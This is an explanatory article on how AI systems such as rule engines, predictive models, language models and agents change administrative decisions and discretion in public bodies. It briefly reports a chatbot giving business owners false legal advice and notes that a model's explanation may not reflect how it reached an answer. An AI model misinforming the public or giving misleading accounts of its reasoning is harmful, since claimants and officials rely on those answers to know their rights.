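# How AI-supported decisions in the public sector differ from human and institutional ones

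## How public bodies decide without AI, and which AI systems now take part

Public bodies such as tax offices, welfare agencies, immigration services and local councils decide what particular people and companies may do, must pay or can receive. For most of the history of modern government, officials (here, everyone who decides or acts for a public body, from caseworker to agency head) made these decisions using statutes, guidelines and paper files. Many public bodies now also use software that checks eligibility, scores cases for risk, answers questions from the public or drafts text, and some have begun to use systems that carry out whole tasks. An official often still signs the result, but the way it is reached has changed, and that change is hard to describe without knowing how public bodies decide without AI.

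### Administrative decisions and discretion

An administrative decision is an act by which a public body settles a person's or organisation's rights, duties or benefits in a particular case. Examples include granting a building permit, stopping child benefit and assessing tax. General regulations and court judgments are not administrative decisions. European usage is similar. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* (1980), on discretionary powers, applies to any individual measure taken in the exercise of public power that directly affects someone's rights, liberties or interests.

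*The Administration and You* (2024), a Council of Europe handbook of administrative law, treats what officials do after a decision, such as paying out the money, as carrying out that decision and not as making a new one. Steps taken before a decision are harder to classify. An official or a computer that picks one tax return in fifty for a closer look has not yet settled anyone's rights, but the people whose returns are picked now face a different procedure from everyone else. A good deal of public-sector AI works at this early stage.

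Discretion is the freedom that the law gives a decision-maker to choose between permitted outcomes. A law that allows a fine of up to 5,000 euros lets the decision-maker choose the amount, whereas a pension law that pays everyone from the age of 67 leaves no choice. ACA-Europe's *Discretionary power (Administrative)*, a glossary entry from the association of the European Union's highest administrative courts, also includes the choice of whether to act at all in its definition.

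### Why the law binds a council more tightly than a firm

Somerset County Council in England banned stag hunting on its land after its members accepted the argument that hunting was cruel. In March 1995 the Court of Appeal held the ban unlawful, in *Regina v Somerset County Council Ex Parte Fewings and Others*, because the council had decided on moral grounds. The Independent's *Law Report* (1995) explained that the council could use the land only for the statutory purposes for which it had acquired it. Sir Thomas Bingham, one of the judges, said that a council may do only what the law expressly or impliedly authorises, whereas a private landowner may do as he likes with his land unless a law stops him.

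Lawyers disagree about whether public bodies always need positive legal authority to act. *Is positive authorisation in law necessary for lawful public body action*, a study from the University of Otago in New Zealand, contrasts Bingham's position with the view, associated with the English case of Malone, that government keeps some freedom to act wherever no law forbids it. The disagreement matters less for administrative decisions because, on either view, an agency that stops a benefit or withdraws a licence is using a statutory power.

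An agency must also use its power for the purpose for which the legislature gave it. The Council of Europe handbook gives the example of a village mayor who refuses a bar licence to protect his own bar. The refusal is unlawful even if other grounds could have justified it.

Public authorities must also treat people in similar situations the same, unless they have an objective justification for doing otherwise. Firms have to obey discrimination law, but a shop may still give one customer a discount and refuse it to the next on a whim. Under the Council of Europe's 1980 recommendation, an authority with discretion applies its guidelines consistently "while at the same time taking account of the particular circumstances of each case". Both requirements are demanding and they are in tension, and much of the debate about automation is over which one to give up.

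A public body also owes people reasons, because a person who does not know the grounds of a decision cannot tell whether the official relied on something irrelevant. When an authority departs from its own guideline to someone's disadvantage, the recommendation entitles that person to hear why. And somebody outside the agency must be able to check. The recommendation provides for a court or other independent body that controls whether the act was legal and that can obtain the information it needs to do so. A higher authority inside the administration may go further and ask whether the decision was a good one. Courts mostly do not: Bingham stressed that the judges' own opinions of hunting were beside the point. (Council of Europe recommendations do not bind states, and national laws differ in the detail, but these demands turn up in some form in most democracies.)

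Welfare offices are held to standards that nobody would impose on a supermarket, partly because claimants cannot go elsewhere. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980), a study of frontline public services in the United States, points out that people can rarely choose their schools, courts and police, and that poor people must also take whatever health care, housing and income support the community arranges for them. A claimant who is treated badly has only the reasons given in the decision letter and the right to have the decision reviewed.

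### Weber, Simon and Lipsky

The law describes how public bodies ought to decide. Three writers have shaped most of the thinking about how they actually do it.

In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber described modern bureaucracy as a hierarchy under general rules. Each office has a fixed area of responsibility, and a higher office supervises it. Trained, salaried officials apply written rules to written files, without regard to who the applicant is. Weber meant this as an ideal type, a deliberately pure model for comparison with real organisations. He thought its great advantage was calculability, meaning that someone who knows the rule and the facts can work out the result in advance. He compared bureaucracy's superiority over older forms of administration to that of machine production over handwork. The parts of government that fit his model best, such as calculating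 a benefit from income and household size, are also the easiest to turn into software.

Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, started instead from the limits of the individual decision-maker, which he called bounded rationality. According to Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon*, he argued that people do not look for the best option because information about the alternatives takes effort to get and nobody can know all the consequences. They "satisfice", Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough, and use rules of thumb to find it. An account by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings distinguishes two kinds of rationality: economists ask which action would maximise utility in a given situation, while Simon asked by what process a person with incomplete information and limited powers of calculation tries to act sensibly.

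A caseworker with sixty open files, for example, cannot investigate each life in full. A form lists the facts she must collect, a guideline narrows the possible outcomes, and the division of labour leaves the medical question to a doctor. On Simon's account, these routines help people with little time and attention make tolerable decisions, and an agency without them would decide worse. Simon applied the same idea to computers. In 1956, he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw built the Logic Theorist, which many people regard as the first AI program (Alexander, 2022, *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Public Sector Decision Making*, a research paper at the University of Ottawa). It searched for proofs in mathematical logic using rules of thumb, much as Simon thought administrators searched for acceptable decisions.

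Lipsky (1969), in *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, wrote about police officers, teachers and lower-court judges. These public employees are at the bottom of the hierarchy, but they deal with citizens all day, have considerable independence, and can do those citizens a lot of good or harm. They have too little time and information, may face threats, and are subject to contradictory public expectations, so they simplify. Judges in big cities, who went through tens of thousands of cases a year, set bail and passed sentence without knowing the defendant's background. A police officer breaking up a bar fight had no time to find out who started it, so he arrested both men.

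Lipsky became famous for the conclusion of his 1980 book that these shortcuts by frontline staff add up to the policy citizens get, even if the legislature intended something else. He used "discretion" more broadly than lawyers do, to mean any freedom to choose that staff have in practice, whether or not a law gave it to them. This definition led him to observe, contrary to Weber, that writing more rules does not reliably reduce discretion. At some point, extra rules give staff more to choose from. The regulations of most American welfare departments, for example, were encyclopaedic and changed constantly, so staff could not follow them all and enforced them selectively.

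Lipsky based his case on observation of American public services in the 1960s and 1970s, and did not measure how much of the outcome frontline staff determine. He acknowledged that political leaders and senior administrators still set benefit levels and the main categories of eligibility, and that some frontline jobs, such as processing gun permits, leave little to decide. He also noticed that reformers sometimes restrict discretion and sometimes expand it. While some health planners gave untrained ambulance dispatchers a fixed scheme for recognising emergencies, others replaced hospital admission clerks with health professionals, who would be more sensitive to the individual patient. Lipsky doubted that such decisions would ever be fully automated, writing that society was not ready "to abandon decisions about people and discretionary intervention to machines and programmed formats".

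### A decision passes through many hands

These accounts differ on where control lies, but none of them describes one person deciding a case alone. Simon made this most explicit in his 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*, which treated an organisation as a network of decisions. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), a post on the philosophy of social science blog Understanding Society, quotes the relevant passages. One named official may carry the final responsibility, but the facts, options and assumptions behind the decision come from many others.

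Many people can shape an ordinary agency's decision on a claim for disability support. Parliament sets the conditions, a ministry writes guidance on what "unable to work" means, and a committee designs the form, which determines what claimants are asked. A clerk sends back incomplete applications. A doctor might then meet the claimant for half an hour and write a report, from which a caseworker who has never met the claimant drafts a refusal. A supervisor with thirty other drafts to approve that day signs it. If the claimant objects, a colleague in another team reviews the file, and after that perhaps a tribunal does. The supervisor's name is on the letter, but the doctor or whoever wrote the guidance may have had more influence on the outcome.

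The fair way to assess an AI system in a public agency is to compare the agency as it was, with its files, guidelines, supervisors and appeals, to the same agency after the system has taken over some of the work. Studies and newspapers often ask instead whether an algorithm is better than a human, usually meaning whether a model predicts more accurately than a caseworker. That comparison can flatter the model, because in practice the supervisor, the review team and the tribunal catch some of the caseworker's mistakes. It can also be unfair to the model, because staff who work with its output may correct it too, and because the caseworker in the study may have had more time and better information than any caseworker in a real office. The agency's decisions can get worse even if the system is more accurate than the caseworker, for instance if the supervisor stops reading the drafts, and they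 can improve even if it is less accurate.

### Four kinds of system

The kind of AI system an agency adds matters a great deal, but research has often been vague about it. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 highly cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025. In 55% of the papers, they could not tell what kind of system had been studied. In 31%, the introduction discussed one kind of system and the study examined another, and in 41% the conclusions were broader than the evidence. The sample favours older papers, which have had more time to collect citations. Still, the figures are a reason to check what kind of system lies behind any finding about "AI in government".

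Rystrøm and colleagues propose classifying systems by practical differences that matter for good government: whether outsiders can inspect the logic, whether the agency can explain a decision to the person concerned, how discrimination might enter, what skills the agency needs, and who is responsible for the result. This gives five classes. The first, hand-coded systems, is what most people call rule-based automation. The second and third, "glass-box" and "black-box" systems, are both predictive models, but an expert can read what the model has learned only in a glass-box system. The fourth is general-purpose systems, of which language models are the main example, and the fifth is AI agents.

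| Kind of system | What goes in | What comes out | What it can do in an office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based automation | Facts in fixed fields, such as income or age | The result that the written rules give for those facts | Calculate, check eligibility, issue routine decisions |
| Predictive model | Data about a new case | A score or a class | Rank cases, flag some for attention, recommend an outcome |
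| Language model | Text of almost any kind, with an instruction | New text | Summarise files, answer questions, draft findings and letters |
| AI agent | A goal, and access to other software | A series of actions | Look up records, fill in forms, pass a case on |

Rule-based automation applies rules that people wrote and learns nothing from data. For example, a program may return "eligible" if the household's income is below a set limit and the applicant has lived in the state long enough. It returns the same answer for the same facts every time. Florida's ACCESS system for public benefits works this way. The typical failure is a programmer's mistake in translating the law into code, or a policy change introduced unnoticed during the translation. Correct and readable code can also do harm. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits to anyone with more than six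 months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave even though the code contains no reference to women.

With a predictive model, nobody writes the decisive rule. Developers give a learning program many past cases whose outcomes they know, and the program works out how strongly each fact goes together with the outcome. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses such a model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The method is logistic regression, which in its basic form estimates a probability as

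p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Here each x is a fact about the case from the records, and each b is a weight the program has learned. An auditor can read the weights and see which facts raise the score. With other predictive models, such as deep neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote), an auditor has no such list. These models often predict better on complicated material such as images, but an expert has to run test cases through one to learn how it behaves. Face recognition is a common example. The Council of Europe handbook describes Glukhin v. Russia, in which the authorities used face recognition to identify and later locate a man who had travelled with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester. The European Court of Human Rights found this use incompatible with the values of a democratic society.

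A language model is trained on a very large body of text, mostly by predicting the next piece of a sentence, and an official can direct it in ordinary language. The same model can summarise a medical report and then draft a letter to the claimant. A supplier has usually trained it, which makes it easy for an agency to adopt but hard to inspect, and the supplier's general test results may reveal little about how well it handles one city's housing rules. New York City had this problem with MyCity, a chatbot for business owners, whose answers included the false information that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Most use is less visible. A survey of British public-sector professionals, cited by Rystrøm and colleagues, found that generative AI was already widespread at work. A model's fluent explanation of its answer can mislead, because it may not correspond to how the model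 arrived at that answer.

An AI agent is usually a language model with access to other software, run by a program that lets it take a step, get the result, and choose the next step until the task is complete. Estonia is rebuilding Bürokratt, originally a chatbot with hand-written rules, so that a language model can fetch information from different government databases to handle a citizen's request. The long-term plan is for Bürokratt to coordinate the agents of different agencies. An official can check a score or a draft before anything happens, but an agent may already have taken some actions by the time its output is checked, so officials have to supervise it while it runs. None of the 91 papers that Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed had studied an agent at work, and only 11 had studied general-purpose systems, so the best-known research on AI in government is mostly about older technology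 than agencies are now buying.

Public bodies often combine these kinds of system. For example, a predictive model trained on data may score every claim, and a hand-written rule then sends each claim above a threshold to an investigator. A person chooses that threshold, and lowering it from 15 to 12 may affect more people than any improvement to the model.

### The steps of a decision

An AI system may take over one part of a decision and leave the rest unchanged, so it helps to divide the decision into steps. The disability claim goes through six steps, as do most administrative decisions, with some variation.

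1. Setting the rule. Parliament lays down the conditions and the ministry writes guidance. When an agency automates, designers also turn the law into code, training data and thresholds, and some of the caseworkers' discretion may move to them.
2. Judging the case. Someone establishes the facts and weighs them against the rule. A predictive model can contribute a score at this point, and a language model a summary of the medical file.
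3. Proposing. The caseworker drafts a refusal, or the system recommends one. Whoever approves it later starts from this proposal and not from a blank page.
4. Approving. An official with the legal power to decide adopts the proposal, changes it or sends it back. Where the system only advises and an official settles the outcome, the arrangement is called decision support; under full automation the software completes this step too.
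5. Giving reasons. The agency tells the claimant what it has decided and on what grounds, in enough detail for the claimant to dispute them.
6. Correcting. The claimant asks for a review or appeals to a tribunal, or the agency discovers the mistake itself. If the cause was a line of code or a badly trained model, the agency also has to find everyone else whose claim went wrong in the same way, including those who never complained.

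## Setting the rule: how discretion moves from caseworkers to designers

Parliament and the ministry set the conditions for a benefit but never settle every detail, and in a paper-based agency the caseworker settles the rest. Software cannot run on a rule with gaps, so somebody, often a designer who will never see a claim, has to decide in advance what counts as income or as living alone. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) followed this change in two Dutch public services, student grants and traffic fines.

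### Street level, screen level, system level

Before computers arrived in the 1960s, officials who awarded Dutch student grants had great freedom. They estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they phoned students to ask how they were doing. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided the student could pay for his own education. Bovens and Zouridis use Lipsky's term "street-level bureaucracy" for this arrangement, where caseworkers handle the whole case and hold most of the discretion.

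At first, computers only stored records and printed letters. But each automated step required the steps before it to follow a standard form, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal. A new law in 1986 specified the assessment in detail. From then on, staff typed in forms, and a person considered an application only if the student objected, an arrangement called a screen-level bureaucracy. By the late 1990s students were starting to enter their own data, so the typists were disappearing too. The remaining staff mostly built, maintained and linked computer systems, which made this a system-level bureaucracy.

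| | Street level | Screen level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles a case | A caseworker | Staff who enter data and pass on the computer's result | Software, unless the person objects |
| What the computer does | Stores records | Assesses the case | Runs the whole process and exchanges data with other agencies |
| Who holds discretion | The caseworker | The caseworker keeps a little; detailed rules and software settle the rest | Designers and the legal staff who work with them |

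Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the new system a camera photographed the number plate and software sent a fixed fine, whatever the circumstances. The law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to large "decision-making factories", which process thousands of similar cases, and did not extend it to teaching, nursing or police work. They expected the change to go furthest where the law has an if-then structure. A law that only lists interests for an official to weigh is much harder to program.

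### The constitutional problem

Bovens and Zouridis welcomed one aspect of the change, because software, unlike a caseworker, does not look out of the window to see who came by car. But the people who turned statutes into decision trees constantly chose definitions, and their choices could matter as much as the caseworkers' had. For instance, the designers of the student-grant software programmed a reading of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court later rejected.

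Supervisors' signatures, objection procedures and appeals developed to control officials who decide single cases. A designer's definition applies to everyone at once, so it is more like legislation, yet no parliament votes on it. Bovens and Zouridis saw this as a separation-of-powers question about whom designers answer to for the way they translate the law. They also worried about rigidity, since software that has no field for relevant facts is as arbitrary in its effect as an official who ignores them.

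They proposed that parliament review the digital version of a law, that statutes include hardship clauses for cases the software cannot handle fairly, and that agencies publish their decision trees and electronic forms so citizens can check them.

Their account slightly overstates how much discretion designers gained. The 1986 law moved some of the caseworkers' discretion to parliament, which had chosen to regulate student grants in detail. How much discretion designers have depends on how much the legislature leaves open.

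In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) returned to the subject with two newer Dutch cases. Computers made 77% of child benefit decisions in 2014, and settled about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Software selected the remaining cases for staff to decide, such as tax returns that matched a fraud-risk rule or benefit claims involving a child born abroad.

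The revision adds software engineers and data analysts to the designers described in 2002. Software engineers now propose many small changes and new links between agencies' data. The agency that collects traffic fines put a group of them in a separate building nearby, where they were free to develop ideas for management to consider. Data analysts look for patterns across all cases, and their findings influence which tax returns agencies check more closely and which debts they pursue. Ministers and senior managers still have to approve the changes, but Zouridis and colleagues found no systematic study of whether democratic control over IT developers had improved.

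They also found that publishing the rules would be difficult in practice, because both systems had grown over many years and even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the software. The people concerned also do not always accept that they are making policy. In *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, Fest, Schaefer and colleagues (2023) found that the police data specialists they studied exercised discretion and knew which public values were at stake, but used various arguments to play down their own responsibility.

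### Policy choices inside a predictive model

Zouridis and colleagues did not cover AI. The designers they describe translate a legal text into code, so a lawyer can compare the code with the statute. The developers of a predictive model have no such text to translate. They choose the outcome it predicts and the data it is trained on, and they or the agency's managers choose the threshold.

Developers choose which outcome a model predicts. A benefits agency may want to predict fraud, but its records cover only what investigators found in the cases they examined. If developers count every overpayment as fraud, the model may learn to pick out people who make honest mistakes on complicated forms. If they count only convictions, the model will have few examples and may miss most fraud. Employment services face a similar choice. Danish caseworkers had a tool that predicted the risk of long-term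 unemployment. According to *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2026), caseworkers noticed that the scores encouraged attention to "easier" clients. A service that wanted to put the hardest cases first might do better to predict who would gain most from help, which needs different data.

The choice of data can add conditions that no legislature approved. Poland's employment service sorted unemployed people partly by their motives for registering, their willingness to accept working conditions and their readiness to move or commute far. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, a 2026 research review by Putri and Syahrina, notes that none of these criteria was in the legislation. The data can also be outdated, as in Portugal, where the employment service's system relied on figures from 2009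 and 2010.

The threshold is the easiest of these choices to analyse, because a short calculation shows what it implies. Suppose a model gives each claim a probability p of being fraudulent, and the agency can either investigate the claim or not. The agency assigns a cost C_FP to investigating an honest claimant (a false positive), a cost C_FN to missing a fraud (a false negative), and zero cost to correct decisions.

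The claimant is honest with probability 1 − p, so investigating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the claim alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Investigating is therefore the cheaper option when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the agency should investigate when p is above

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If an agency considers a missed fraud four times as bad as a wrongful investigation, its threshold for investigating someone is a fraud probability of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If it considers the two errors equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. At the lower threshold, the agency will investigate some people who are almost 80% likely to be honest by its own model's estimate.

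Suppose 6,000 claims score between 0.2 and 0.5, with an average of 0.3. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 sends all 6,000 to investigators, without anyone having to read a file first. If the probabilities are accurate, about 1,800 of these claims are fraudulent, and the other 4,200 come from honest people who are now under investigation.

By the same formula, any threshold t implies that a missed fraud is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a wrongful investigation, so a threshold of 0.05 implies a ratio of 19 to 1. An agency that picks its threshold simply to give its investigators enough work has still adopted a ratio, perhaps without anyone there having thought about it.

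All this assumes that the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about one in five claims with a score of 0.2 really is fraudulent. A ranking such as Allegheny County's scores from 1 to 20 would first have to be converted into probabilities. The formula also treats every wrongful investigation as equally harmful, although a family whose payments stop during the investigation loses far more than someone who has to answer a letter. The agency that sets C_FP usually doesn't bear this harm itself.

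*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) compares six state and county systems, with a central focus on who bears the consequences of errors. Michigan's MiDAS system could flag people for unemployment insurance fraud without any official looking at the case, and the state then demanded repayment with a heavy penalty. It falsely accused roughly 40,000 people. Los Angeles County uses a predictive model to find people at risk of homelessness, where a false positive means someone receives help they might have managed without. In Washington State, the design document for a programme supporting young people who leave foster care records which kind of error the designers chose to tolerate.

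Dedyaev concludes that who bears the consequences of a system's errors matters more than the type of model in determining whether the system mainly supports people or mainly controls them. The evidence is suggestive at best. The paper compares fraud detection with homelessness prevention, and because their purposes differ, it cannot isolate the effect of who bears the consequences. One researcher coded all the documents, and the paper at one point describes MiDAS, which started in 2013, as a product of the pandemic. But Washington's document shows that an agency can state openly, before it builds a system, which kind of error it would rather make.

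### Prompts as rules, and the supplier behind them

An official can set a rule for a language model just by writing a paragraph. Suppose the official tells the model to flag every disability claim "without a credible medical basis". That prompt functions as ministry guidance does, since it applies to every claim and much depends on what "credible" means. But ministry guidance normally involves several people and has a date and an author, while one person can write a prompt in an afternoon and change it the next day. Unless the agency publishes the prompt, claimants cannot read the rule applied to them or know whether the agency departed from it in their case.

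A prompt also differs from code because it can produce an answer even when one of its terms is undefined. A programmer has to define "credible" before the software will run, but a language model will apply the word in whatever sense it learned in training, so part of the rule comes from the company that trained the model. American officials used a prompt with an undefined key term to screen humanities grants.

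*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) distinguishes three levels of control. The supplier uses alignment training to steer the model towards chosen values such as safety and honesty. The organisation that buys access writes the prompts and arranges the workflow, and the individual user asks the questions. Buyers and users can adjust their own levels but cannot undo the supplier's training. Park calls the range of recommendations they can still obtain the "behavioural feasible set".

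To measure it, Park gave four models 20 business dilemmas with two defensible options each. In one, tests at a food plant show contamination below the legal limit but rising. The company can continue production and monitor the levels, or stop and look for the source. In each dilemma, one option (here, stopping) fitted the values that suppliers train for, and the other served the company's commercial interests. Park presented each dilemma neutrally, and then with an added sentence or two about duties to shareholders, a financial crisis or competition. Park ran each version 50 times, which produced 4,000 answers per model. Park counted a reversal when a model favoured the supplier-aligned option in the neutral version but mostly recommended the commercial one under pressure.

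| Model | Dilemmas in which it favoured the supplier-aligned option by default | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

Park explains the pattern by supposing that training leaves a model a limited budget for moving away from its default. If a model recommends an option with probability p₀ by default, the smallest shift that brings it to even odds is

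½ × ln(1 / (4p₀(1 − p₀)))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is 0.51 when p₀ is 0.9 and 1.61 when p₀ is 0.99, so a firm default is much harder to overturn than a mild one. Consistent with this, the trained version of Llama reversed in two of the four dilemmas where the required shift was smallest and in none of the nine where it was largest. Nobody can observe the budget itself, and the formula gives only how large it would have to be.

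The fall from 66.7% to 8.8% is less dramatic than it looks. In the ten dilemmas where untrained Llama leaned towards the supplier-aligned option, it chose that option only 58% of the time on average, so a small shift was enough to count as a reversal. The training that separates the two versions also teaches the model to follow instructions as well as to hold certain values. Park concludes that better prompting cannot solve the problem, but the experiment tried only three short prompts in business settings, on small models. It did not test what happens when a model is told that a statute requires the other option, which is the case a public body would care about most. Many agencies would also welcome a model that does not sacrifice food safety in a budget crisis.

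The difference between suppliers is harder to dismiss. In the dilemmas about harm to third parties, GPT-5 mini reversed in seven of nine tests and Claude Haiku 4.5 in one. An agency that switches supplier may therefore change the outcomes of its cases even if it keeps the same prompt.

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) studied a task closer to government work in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*. In April 2026 they asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the national social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve spending areas, split into 72 smaller categories. Every model received the same prompt, which gave the size of the budget and a short description of the country's problems. They ran each combination of model and country six times, for 48 runs in all.

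For Spain, GPT-4o gave pensions and older people an average of 7.9% of the budget, DeepSeek 16.4% and Claude 25.6%. The prompt set the Spanish budget at 390 billion dollars, so the gap between GPT-4o and Claude is about 69 billion dollars. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each divided the budget almost the same way for Spain and Germany, while Claude put pensions first in Spain and health first in Germany.

All four models allocated far less to pensions than the 40 to 45% that European countries spend, and they gave housing about four times its real share. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reflect what people talk about more than what governments pay for. But at least part of the result has a simpler explanation, which is that only five of the 72 categories concerned pensions and older people. An even split would have given them 6.9%, close to GPT-4o's figure. The list also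 included education and the environment, which are not counted in the European social-spending figures used for comparison. The researchers' choice of categories therefore probably skewed the answers, much as an agency's prompt would.

All the models received the same form, so the form cannot be why they differed. Some of the published test statistics are impossibly large for 24 runs per country, so the averages are more reliable. Claude's six figures for Spanish pensions were all between about 24% and 26%, far above GPT-4o's average. Newer models may well divide the money differently, which is awkward for an agency because a supplier's update could change a rule that the agency never wrote down.

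### Whether discretion disappears or moves

The curtailment thesis is the claim that automation removes frontline discretion. In *Automation and discretion*, de Boer and Raaphorst (2021) tested a version of it with data on 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority. They expected that automated decision support would make inspectors feel they had less discretion, and that this feeling would make them stricter.

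Automation was associated with less perceived discretion and with a more "legal" style of inspection, which stresses rules and sanctions. But the loss of perceived discretion did not explain the change in style. Automation was also associated with inspectors taking more account of the opinions of others, such as colleagues, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicted. De Boer and Raaphorst conclude that they found no evidence that automation curtails discretion. That seems too strong, given that perceived discretion fell. Their results did not support the theory about the consequences of that fall. Because they surveyed only inspectors, they could not see whether anyone else had gained the discretion that inspectors felt they had lost.

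Putri and Syahrina compared 21 empirical studies published between 2020 and 2025. Frontline discretion shrank in most of the 13 studies of welfare and public health and the four of employment services. In two studies of routine administration and one of courts, the systems limited officials in some ways and helped them in others. In the single study classed as policing, on Dutch national security, officials worked much as they had before. Putri and Syahrina attribute these differences to how standardised the decisions were before automation.

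That fits Bovens and Zouridis's point about if-then laws, but there is only one study on police and one on courts, which is very little evidence, and ten of the 21 studies come from Sweden or the Netherlands. The sector alone also doesn't determine how much discretion caseworkers keep. Polish caseworkers rarely departed from their system's classification, while Portuguese caseworkers doing similar work kept a great deal of freedom because their system was immature and poorly integrated.

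The review is more useful on where the discretion went. In Poland it passed to the policymakers who designed the categories and the scoring. Estonia's unemployment insurance law is so strict that it leaves nothing to interpret once parliament has passed it. American child-welfare workers exercised discretion less officially, by adjusting the scores they entered into an algorithm so that foster care payments would rise. Putri and Syahrina also say that discretion moved to employers and landlords who supply data to benefit systems. That is too broad a use of the word, because an employer who reports wages affects the outcome but does not choose between permitted outcomes.

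Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI can also give front-line officials more discretion. Software takes over routine checks, which leaves officials more time for complicated cases, and a language model lets a caseworker query data in plain language instead of waiting for an analyst. Their paper is conceptual, and its main cases involve older technology. In the Spanish region of Valencia, a system called SALER warns of irregularities in public procurement. Civil servants may interpret or reject its alerts, although some inspectors found its logic hard to follow.

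Both papers discuss the Swedish municipality of Mölndal but draw opposite conclusions from it. Goldsmith and Yang write that software handling routine eligibility checks for social assistance freed caseworkers to spend time with clients. Putri and Syahrina list Mölndal among the places where decisions moved away from frontline staff. Both can be right, because deciding who is eligible and deciding how to help are different kinds of discretion. A caseworker can lose one while gaining the other, which a single overall measure of discretion would miss.

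A caseworker can soften a rule for one family and apply it strictly to the next, but once designers have put the rule into code, as Dedyaev points out, an agency can soften it only by redesigning the system. Some systems are much harder to change than others. In Michigan, one administrative decision started the automated fraud findings, but it took nine years of court cases and new legislation to stop them and compensate the people accused. In the Swedish municipalities that Goldsmith and Yang describe, caseworkers who noticed that the software was misclassifying applications changed the rules together with the IT staff.

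## Judging the case: official judgement and model output compared

Once a rule is in place, somebody has to apply it to a person. For example, a 52-year-old warehouse worker might claim disability support after a back injury. On the form, she ticks "yes" to being able to walk 200 metres. In a letter deep in the file, her physiotherapist writes that she has to lie down for the rest of the day afterwards.

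### One claim, three ways of judging it

A caseworker who reads the letter can phone her and ask what an ordinary week looks like. He may conclude that the guideline, which mentions only distance, does not fit her case, and then ask the doctor another question or go to his supervisor. A caseworker with sixty open files may do none of this because he never gets to the letter. Seeing the person can also mislead an official, as when the Dutch official watched a student arrive by car but did not know who had paid for it.

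A predictive model uses only the inputs its developers chose in advance, perhaps a claimant's age, diagnosis, occupation and answers on the form. It compares these values with those of past claimants. If the model is accurate, a result of 0.35 means that about 35 in 100 people with similar values had the outcome the developers chose to predict. Whether this claimant has the same outcome may depend on something the model has no field for, such as the afternoons she spends lying down.

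A language model can process the whole file, including the letter, and write a finding that looks much like an official's. But it works from what is in the file. Unless the agency has added a step for questions, nobody phones the claimant. If the letter is missing, the model may write an equally fluent finding without it.

Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, tested more than 30 language models for Dutch government use and found that a model could score well on factual questions without being good at acknowledging what it did not know. Experts at the City of Amsterdam had asked for a distinction between these two abilities. They could accept a model that failed to answer, as long as it was honest about its limits. However, the factual questions came from general knowledge tests, and a model that admits it does not know a general fact may still overlook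 missing information in a claimant's file.

### Prediction and evaluation

A clerk can check a prediction that a defendant will come back to court by seeing whether he appears on the day of the hearing. Deciding whether a 20% risk of absence justifies jailing him requires an evaluation of what ought to be done, and no later event will show whether that evaluation was right.

Most public decisions involve both prediction and evaluation, in very different proportions. Choosing which restaurants to inspect or which tax returns to audit mainly requires good predictions. Setting a fine, interpreting "undue hardship" and judging how a new building would affect an old street mainly require evaluation. Child protection relies heavily on both, since someone has to estimate how likely a child is to come to harm at home and then decide how much risk justifies taking the child away. A predictive model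 can help with the estimate, but whoever sets the threshold for acting on it decides how much risk is too much.

The warehouse worker's claim fits neither description well. It depends on her present condition and on what "unable to work" means. Developers could still train a model on past approvals and refusals, but the model would then predict what caseworkers used to decide. If caseworkers were too quick to refuse people with back pain, an accurate model would reproduce that error.

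### Outcomes that nobody observes

Incomplete records are a problem even for pure prediction. A court learns whether a defendant returns to court only if a judge released him. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the outcomes (labels) exist only for people whom earlier officials treated in a certain way.

For defendants with the same recorded facts x, the true risk of missing court is

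P(miss | x) = P(released | x) × P(miss | x, released) + P(jailed | x) × P(miss | x, jailed)

Court records don't show what share of jailed defendants would have missed their hearing if a judge had released them. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. A judge releases 60 of them, and 12 miss their hearing. A model trained on the released defendants will estimate the risk at 12/60, or 20%. But the true figure for the whole group is 12% if all 40 jailed defendants would have attended, and 52% if none of them would have. The judge may well have had reasons for jailing those 40 that never entered the records, such as how they behaved in court, in which case 20% is too low.

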